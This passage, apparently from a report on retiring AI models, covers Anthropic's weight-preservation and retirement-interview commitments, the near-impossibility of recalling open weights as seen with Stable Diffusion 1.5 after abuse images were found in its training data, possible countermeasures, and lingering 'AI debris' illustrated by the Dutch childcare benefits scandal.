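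Anthropic calls possible harm to the model the most speculative of these concerns. Nobody knows whether language models have experiences that matter morally. Retirement can harm them only if they do, and even then it is unclear whether it would, since a retired model is a stored file that its provider can run again. Deleting the weights would be more serious because nobody could undo it. This uncertainty justifies cheap precautions such as keeping the file, but not keeping an unsafe model in service for the model's sake, because the people it could hurt certainly have experiences.

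### Preserved weights and Claude Opus 3

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models it uses heavily inside the company from then on. Anthropic also promised to interview each model about its development and use before retiring it, and to record any preferences the model has about future models, but it did not promise to act on those preferences.

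In Anthropic's first trial of interviewing a model about its retirement, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave mostly neutral answers. The answers included requests for a standard interview process and more help for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a support page for people moving between models. Both measures are sensible whether or not the answers reflected a real preference.

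Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that after retiring Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, the company kept it available to all paying users of its chat service, and to developers on request. It chose Opus 3 because many users and researchers were fond of it. The model's interview responses expressed interest in sharing its writing outside conversations with users, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter, with weekly essays planned for at least three months. Staff review the essays before posting them but don't edit them.

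Anthropic admits that the interviews are an imperfect way to learn a model's preferences, since the setting can bias the answers. The company also trained the model it interviews, so a calm reply about retirement may mostly reflect that training. Continued access has a firmer justification because it spares users the loss of the model and lets researchers run new tests, even if the model has no preferences.

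The company has not promised the same for other models, because each one it keeps running adds to its costs. It preserves most of them only in storage, where outside researchers cannot test them. The promise to preserve models also covers only the weights, not the surrounding software that investigators would need to replay an old incident. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to keep access after a shutdown by paying for dedicated capacity, though a university is less likely to afford this than a large company.

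## What remains after a model is withdrawn

Retiring a hosted model ends its normal use, but the publisher of an open-weight model can only stop offering its own copy, and other copies keep working. Hosted models also leave things behind, such as the text they generated and the habits of people who relied on them.

### Why nobody can recall open weights

A model's weights are a file or a set of files. Comfy Org's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*, a software company's backup of an old image model, lists the entire model as one file of 4.27 gigabytes, or 2.13 in a less precise format. Either version fits on a memory stick. Anyone who has the file can run the model without an internet connection, so the publisher can't switch it off. Weights are a list of numbers, so they can't check for updates as many programs do when they start.

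*Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) argues that the benefits of open release outweigh its risks, but counts it as a drawback that developers cannot recall or update released copies.

People also change the weights and share the result, often a fine-tuned descendant made by training the model a little further on their own data. Constellation Research quotes an August 2026 count of 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, with about 180 to 210 more appearing each day. If Alibaba deleted the originals, all of these models would remain.

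Two models with the same structure can also be merged by averaging their weights:

W = aW₁ + (1 − a)W₂

When two models are merged with a = 0.6, each number in the new model is 60% of the corresponding number in the first model plus 40% of that in the second. Merging makes it hard to trace models derived from a withdrawn one. A website can recognise an exact copy of a banned file by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents, but a merged model has a different hash from both of the models it was made from. Saving a model in a less precise format also changes its hash.

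Some people share only their changes to a model, as a small add-on file. An add-on usually works only with the model it was made for or a closely related one, so a large collection of add-ons gives people a reason to keep the old model.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

The best-documented attempt to withdraw an open model is that of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates images from text. The American company Runway released it in October 2022, building on work by a university research group in Munich, with computing power from Stability AI. Its training images came from LAION-5B, an index of billions of online images and captions compiled by the nonprofit LAION.

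In June 2023, the child-safety nonprofit Thorn and the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that offenders were using the model to make sexual images of children. That December, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported abuse images in the training data as well. The digital fingerprints of many hundreds of images in LAION-5B matched those of known child abuse material. Classifiers and searches for similar images found more candidates, which outside organisations verified. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* says that the researchers themselves did not view the abuse images.

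The count covers all of LAION-5B, but the developers trained Stable Diffusion on only part of it, so the count doesn't show how many of the images the model learned from. LAION took the dataset offline immediately. In August 2024 it published a new version, having removed more than 2,000 links to suspected abuse images, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Thiel praised the improvement and said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce such material.

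Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face on 29 August, days after David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, asked the company why the model was still available. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained" and did not mention child abuse. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* says that Runway likely acted because of such enquiries, but that nobody has confirmed this. Companies give similar reasons when they retire hosted models, and rarely mention a fault.

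The removal came 22 months after release and eight months after Thiel's report, but copies of the model remained available. Hugging Face data show that someone created a backup on the site that same day. Hugging Face's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*, a copy of that backup, was still online in July 2026. Its description says that the main file is identical to Runway's and that the purpose is to preserve the model for uses such as testing old software.

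Another copy became the usual replacement. Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page showed 2.98 million monthly downloads for it in January 2025, 3.77 million that April and 2.36 million in November, more than a year after Runway withdrew the original. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* explains that the site counts requests for certain files, and that automated software can request the same file repeatedly. The figures therefore don't show how many people downloaded the copy, but they are far too high for a model that had dropped out of use. Most of the people behind the requests presumably had lawful purposes.

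### What people learned and what changed

The abuse images Thiel discovered were in the dataset before anyone trained the model on it, and a check against the same databases could have found many of them before release. The model had also been able to produce abuse images from the start, though people learned this only later.

After release, hobbyists trained Runway's model further on adult sexual images, and Thorn found that offenders preferred these versions to the original. In Thorn's samples from online communities of offenders, the share of AI-generated abuse images that looked like photographs rose from about 66% in June 2023 to 82.8% in a later check. Photorealistic AI images stayed at around 1% of all the abuse files shared there. Unless the rise reflects differences between the samples, the added realism must have come from further-trained versions, better techniques or other models,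 because Runway's own weights were fixed.

Britain is making it a crime to possess, supply or modify a model "trained or adapted" to generate child abuse material. *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels*, from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works to remove abuse images from the internet, quotes the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, on the change. The offence would clearly cover a descendant of Stable Diffusion 1.5 made for that purpose, but probably not Stable Diffusion 1.5 itself, which its developers built for general use.

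Runway could not have fully solved the problem by training a new version on data without the abuse images. Thorn explains that a model can also produce abuse images by combining things it learned separately from lawful pictures, and that hobbyists can add what a developer left out. It concludes that even careful developers would have had a limited effect unless the hobbyists had been careful too. Cleaning the data is still worth doing, because using a record of a child's abuse to build a product wrongs that child whatever the model later produces.

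### Do old models lose their appeal?

Eiras and colleagues argue that old copies of open models should become less of a concern as closed models improve. Closed models are often better than open ones, and their providers can monitor them, so attackers should have less use for an old open model. This argument holds only if people move to better models when they appear and those models are harder to misuse.

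People lose interest in most open models quickly. Hugging Face (2026) reports that engagement peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. But this average is a poor guide to how long interest in a famous model lasts, because it includes so many obscure ones. About half of the models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads in total, while the top 200 account for 49.6% of all downloads.

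Models also stay in use after attention to them fades. According to theCUBE Research, no model published in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded on Hugging Face that year, and only one of those 25 was also among the 25 that users liked most. For example, a small model that helps software compare the meanings of texts had about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, years after its release, because so many products include it. Although this model isn't generative, an image model can become part of people's routines in the same way.

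Stable Diffusion 1.5 has lasted despite its poor quality. It came last or nearly last on almost every measure in *Stable Diffusion 1.5 Benchmark Results*, by the design-software company IMG.LY. The University of Virginia's *image generation guide* still calls it practical for people who already have a workflow for it, and notes that the Stable Diffusion family has thousands of fine-tuned versions and add-ons and suits modest computers. Monthly downloads of the main copy fell by 37% between April and November 2025. This may be the start of the decline that Eiras and colleagues expected, but three readings are too few to establish a trend.

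People who want illegal images care more about avoiding refusals than about image quality, because a provider will block their requests and perhaps report them. *Unveiling AI's Threats to Child Protection* (2025) found that users of dark-web forums discussed software that runs on their own computers without a cloud service. Thorn, whose account runs to September 2024, found that descendants of Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still offenders' most popular choice, although newer and better image models were available by then.

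Offenders take up new models that offer something the old ones lack. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports that analysts found 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. The IWF cautions that the total depends partly on where its analysts look, but it also points to the much wider availability of open video models that year. These offenders apparently moved to newer models, as the argument predicts, but the newer models were also open, so no provider was monitoring their use.

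The newest tools may be easier to misuse. Euronews' *Infinite violations AI fuels surge in extreme child abuse imagery report finds* (2026) quotes the IWF's finding that single applications now remove the need for technical skill. Such tools could make Stable Diffusion 1.5 obsolete among offenders without preventing any abuse. IWF (2026) found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, but that total doesn't show how many came from Stable Diffusion 1.5.

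The argument that old models lose their appeal is therefore weak for this kind of misuse. It may be stronger where attackers need the best model available, as with difficult hacking, because an old open model may not be good enough. Even then, it offers little reassurance if the next open model is good enough.

### The benefits of lasting access

The permanence that makes a dangerous model hard to withdraw also protects people who depend on a harmless one. A company that builds on an open model can keep using the same weights as long as it has a computer that can run them. Open weights also let a hospital process patients' records on its own machines, and let speakers of a language that large companies neglect adapt a model to it.

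Governments have a similar interest. Hugging Face notes that countries can run open models on their own hardware, under their own laws, and so depend less on foreign cloud companies. No one abroad could cut off their access to these models as suddenly as customers lost Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

Open weights let researchers repeat an experiment on exactly the same model. Mitra could make new attacks for four generations of Gemma only because the older models were still available, whereas researchers can no longer run the original GPT-4o snapshot through OpenAI's standard API. Openness also helped expose the fault in Stable Diffusion's training data. Outside researchers such as Thiel could examine LAION-5B only because the dataset was public.

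These are good reasons to want open models in general, but weaker reasons to keep this one on public websites. Researchers who need the original could get it from an archive that checks who they are. Most other users could move to a newer open model, although they would lose time and probably some of their add-ons. That inconvenience has to be weighed against the interests of the children in the images, who never agreed to any of this. The case for removing public copies is strong even if some copies remain.

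### What can still be done

Several measures remain possible after a release, and one has to come before it. They reach quite different people.

| Measure | Whom it affects | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by hosts | People who look for the model on those sites | People who have a copy or find another source |
| Warnings | People who read the model's page | People who don't read it or don't care |
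| Licence terms | Companies and researchers who follow them | Anyone willing to break them |
| Staged release | Users of a model whose weights are not yet public | Everyone, once the weights are public |
| Duties on those who run the model | Companies and websites that authorities can identify | Private users offline, unless police find them |

Removing a model works only if many hosts cooperate. Thorn found no sign that GitHub or Civitai, which also offered Stable Diffusion 1.5, had removed it as Runway had. Hugging Face told Harris and a co-author that it had not taken the model down itself. It did disable access to a copy of the LAION-5B dataset after Thorn reported it.

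Thorn describes a consensus among several leading technology companies and child-safety groups that hosts should remove models capable of producing child abuse images, at least until someone adds protections. Hugging Face helped write the paper that Thorn cites for this, but copies of the model were still on its site in August 2026. Thorn says that companies often don't know which models qualify, but this can hardly explain why the most notorious one was still available. Thorn also says that sites have a financial incentive to keep offering models.

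Removing a model from the main sites would deter people who are merely curious and stop software from fetching it automatically, but it would have little effect on a determined offender. Hosts could block exact copies by their hashes, but would need human reviewers or better software to find converted, merged and fine-tuned versions.

Warnings are easy to add, but people have to keep them up to date. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, the description attached to one copy still online in August 2026, says that the training data included adult material and that the model is unfit for products without extra safety measures. It doesn't mention the child abuse images found in that data in 2023. Whoever made the copy copied the old description with the weights, so a company reading it in 2026 could miss the most important fact about the model.

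A model's licence also stays with its copies. In August 2026, Hugging Face hosted a converted version of the model under the original licence. The licence matters to a business that could be sued, but Eiras and colleagues point out that well-meaning users often miss later changes to a licence and malicious users ignore it altogether.

**Staged release** means giving access to a few people first and widening it gradually. Barrett and colleagues list it among the controls for developers to consider. A developer can learn from each stage while it can still stop the release, but only if the stages are long enough. Thorn and Stanford reported the misuse of Stable Diffusion 1.5 eight months after its release, and Thiel's finding came after 14 months. A three-month trial would probably have ended before either. Checking the training images against databases of known abuse material, as the Stanford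 Internet Observatory recommends, would have been quicker and more certain.

**Duties on those who run a model** can apply to copies that the publisher cannot control. Replicate's *stable diffusion v1 5* page shows that a commercial service was still running the model for customers in January 2026. Such a company has the same controls over its copy as the provider of a hosted model, and regulators can find it easily. The EU's ban on sexual deepfakes applies to such services. It is much harder to regulate a person running a model at home, though possession offences give police grounds to act when they find an adapted model on a suspect's computer.

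People disagree about how much responsibility developers should bear. Eiras and colleagues want laws against improper use, and think developers should not be liable when others misuse a model that wasn't built to encourage it. Thorn thinks voluntary commitments won't be enough and wants legislation that makes developers prevent harm from the start. The two positions overlap, because a law could require developers to check their training data without making them liable for every later crime. That duty would apply while developers could still act.

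### What hosted models leave behind

Switching off a hosted model prevents new output, but its earlier output remains. Code it wrote using a vulnerable library keeps running, its advice stays in people's files, and other developers may have trained their own models on its text. If any of those models are open-weight, some of the retired model's behavior may persist in copies that no one can recall.

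Stored answers can also mislead the model's successor. Suppose a hospital used a hosted model to summarise 200,000 patient records, and 0.5% of the summaries left out a drug allergy. When the provider retires the model, 1,000 wrong summaries remain. If staff happen to notice and correct 5% of the remaining errors each month, then after a year

1,000 × 0.95^12 ≈ 540

are still wrong. A new model that reads the summaries will repeat the mistake, even if it would have handled the original records perfectly. The hospital could find the errors much faster if it had marked which summaries the model wrote.

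Work routines and skills can also change. If doctors have stopped writing summaries themselves, new staff may never have learned how. The hospital may then be unable to fall back on human staff as agreed.

### Frimpong's "AI debris"

In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) gives that name to the institutional, social and technical remnants of an AI system that still influence decisions, trust or skills after people stop using the system. Frimpong divides them into six types and gives auditors a question for each.

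| Type of debris | Question for an auditor |
|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do outsiders still distrust the institution in general? |
| Accountability | Can the institution name someone responsible for putting things right? |
| Capability | Could staff do the task competently without the system? |
| Data | Do current records still contain the system's classifications? |
| Procedural | Do work routines still assume that the system's results exist? |
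| Equity | Are particular people still suffering from its past decisions? |

Frimpong's main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning system to flag benefit claims that might be fraudulent. The system treated dual nationality as a sign of risk and disproportionately targeted families with a migration background. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. The authority had often demanded tens of thousands of euros from them.

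The consequences outlasted the system. Families went into debt or bankruptcy, and youth-protection services took children from their homes in more than 1,600 cases. The government resigned in January 2021. That year, official reports showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

This case is strong evidence that harm can continue after an authority turns a system off, but weaker evidence about what the software caused, because officials demanded the money and the inquiry condemned the authority's conduct. An unfair policy carried out by hand could have left many of the same debts. The system was also a risk classifier, not a generative model, so the case illustrates what a chatbot used for official decisions could leave behind but does not show how often this happens.

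The second example is a recruiting tool that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017. It learned from ten years of past hiring, mostly of men, and marked down applications that contained the word "women's". Amazon abandoned the project when it couldn't reliably remove the bias. Frimpong suggests that the tool could have had a lasting effect on recruiters' habits, but admits that no independent account shows this happened. The suggestion is an inference from how such systems can affect people.

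The press reported the bias in detail but almost nothing about what followed, and Frimpong treats that silence as informative. This is a fair criticism of how little companies disclose. But the press would probably have been just as silent if the tool had no lasting effect, especially since recruiters reportedly did not rely on its scores alone. The case therefore does not add to the evidence that AI debris is common.

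Frimpong proposes a procedure for shutting a system down. An organisation would first save the system's outputs and decision logs. It would then check its records for contamination, compare work routines with those from before the system was introduced, and test whether staff can still do the job. People harmed by past decisions could still challenge them, and a named officer would be responsible for any remaining risk. Saving the outputs would let the hospital search all 200,000 summaries for the errors instead of waiting for staff to find them by chance.

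Frimpong acknowledges that organisations following the procedure would be collecting the evidence most likely to be used against them. If it were voluntary, those with the least to hide would adopt it first. Frimpong therefore wants regulators or large customers to require it, with some legal protection for honest reports, as in aviation. That protection would need limits, because a pilot who reports a near miss has usually hurt nobody, whereas a family wrongly accused of fraud needs the records to claim compensation.
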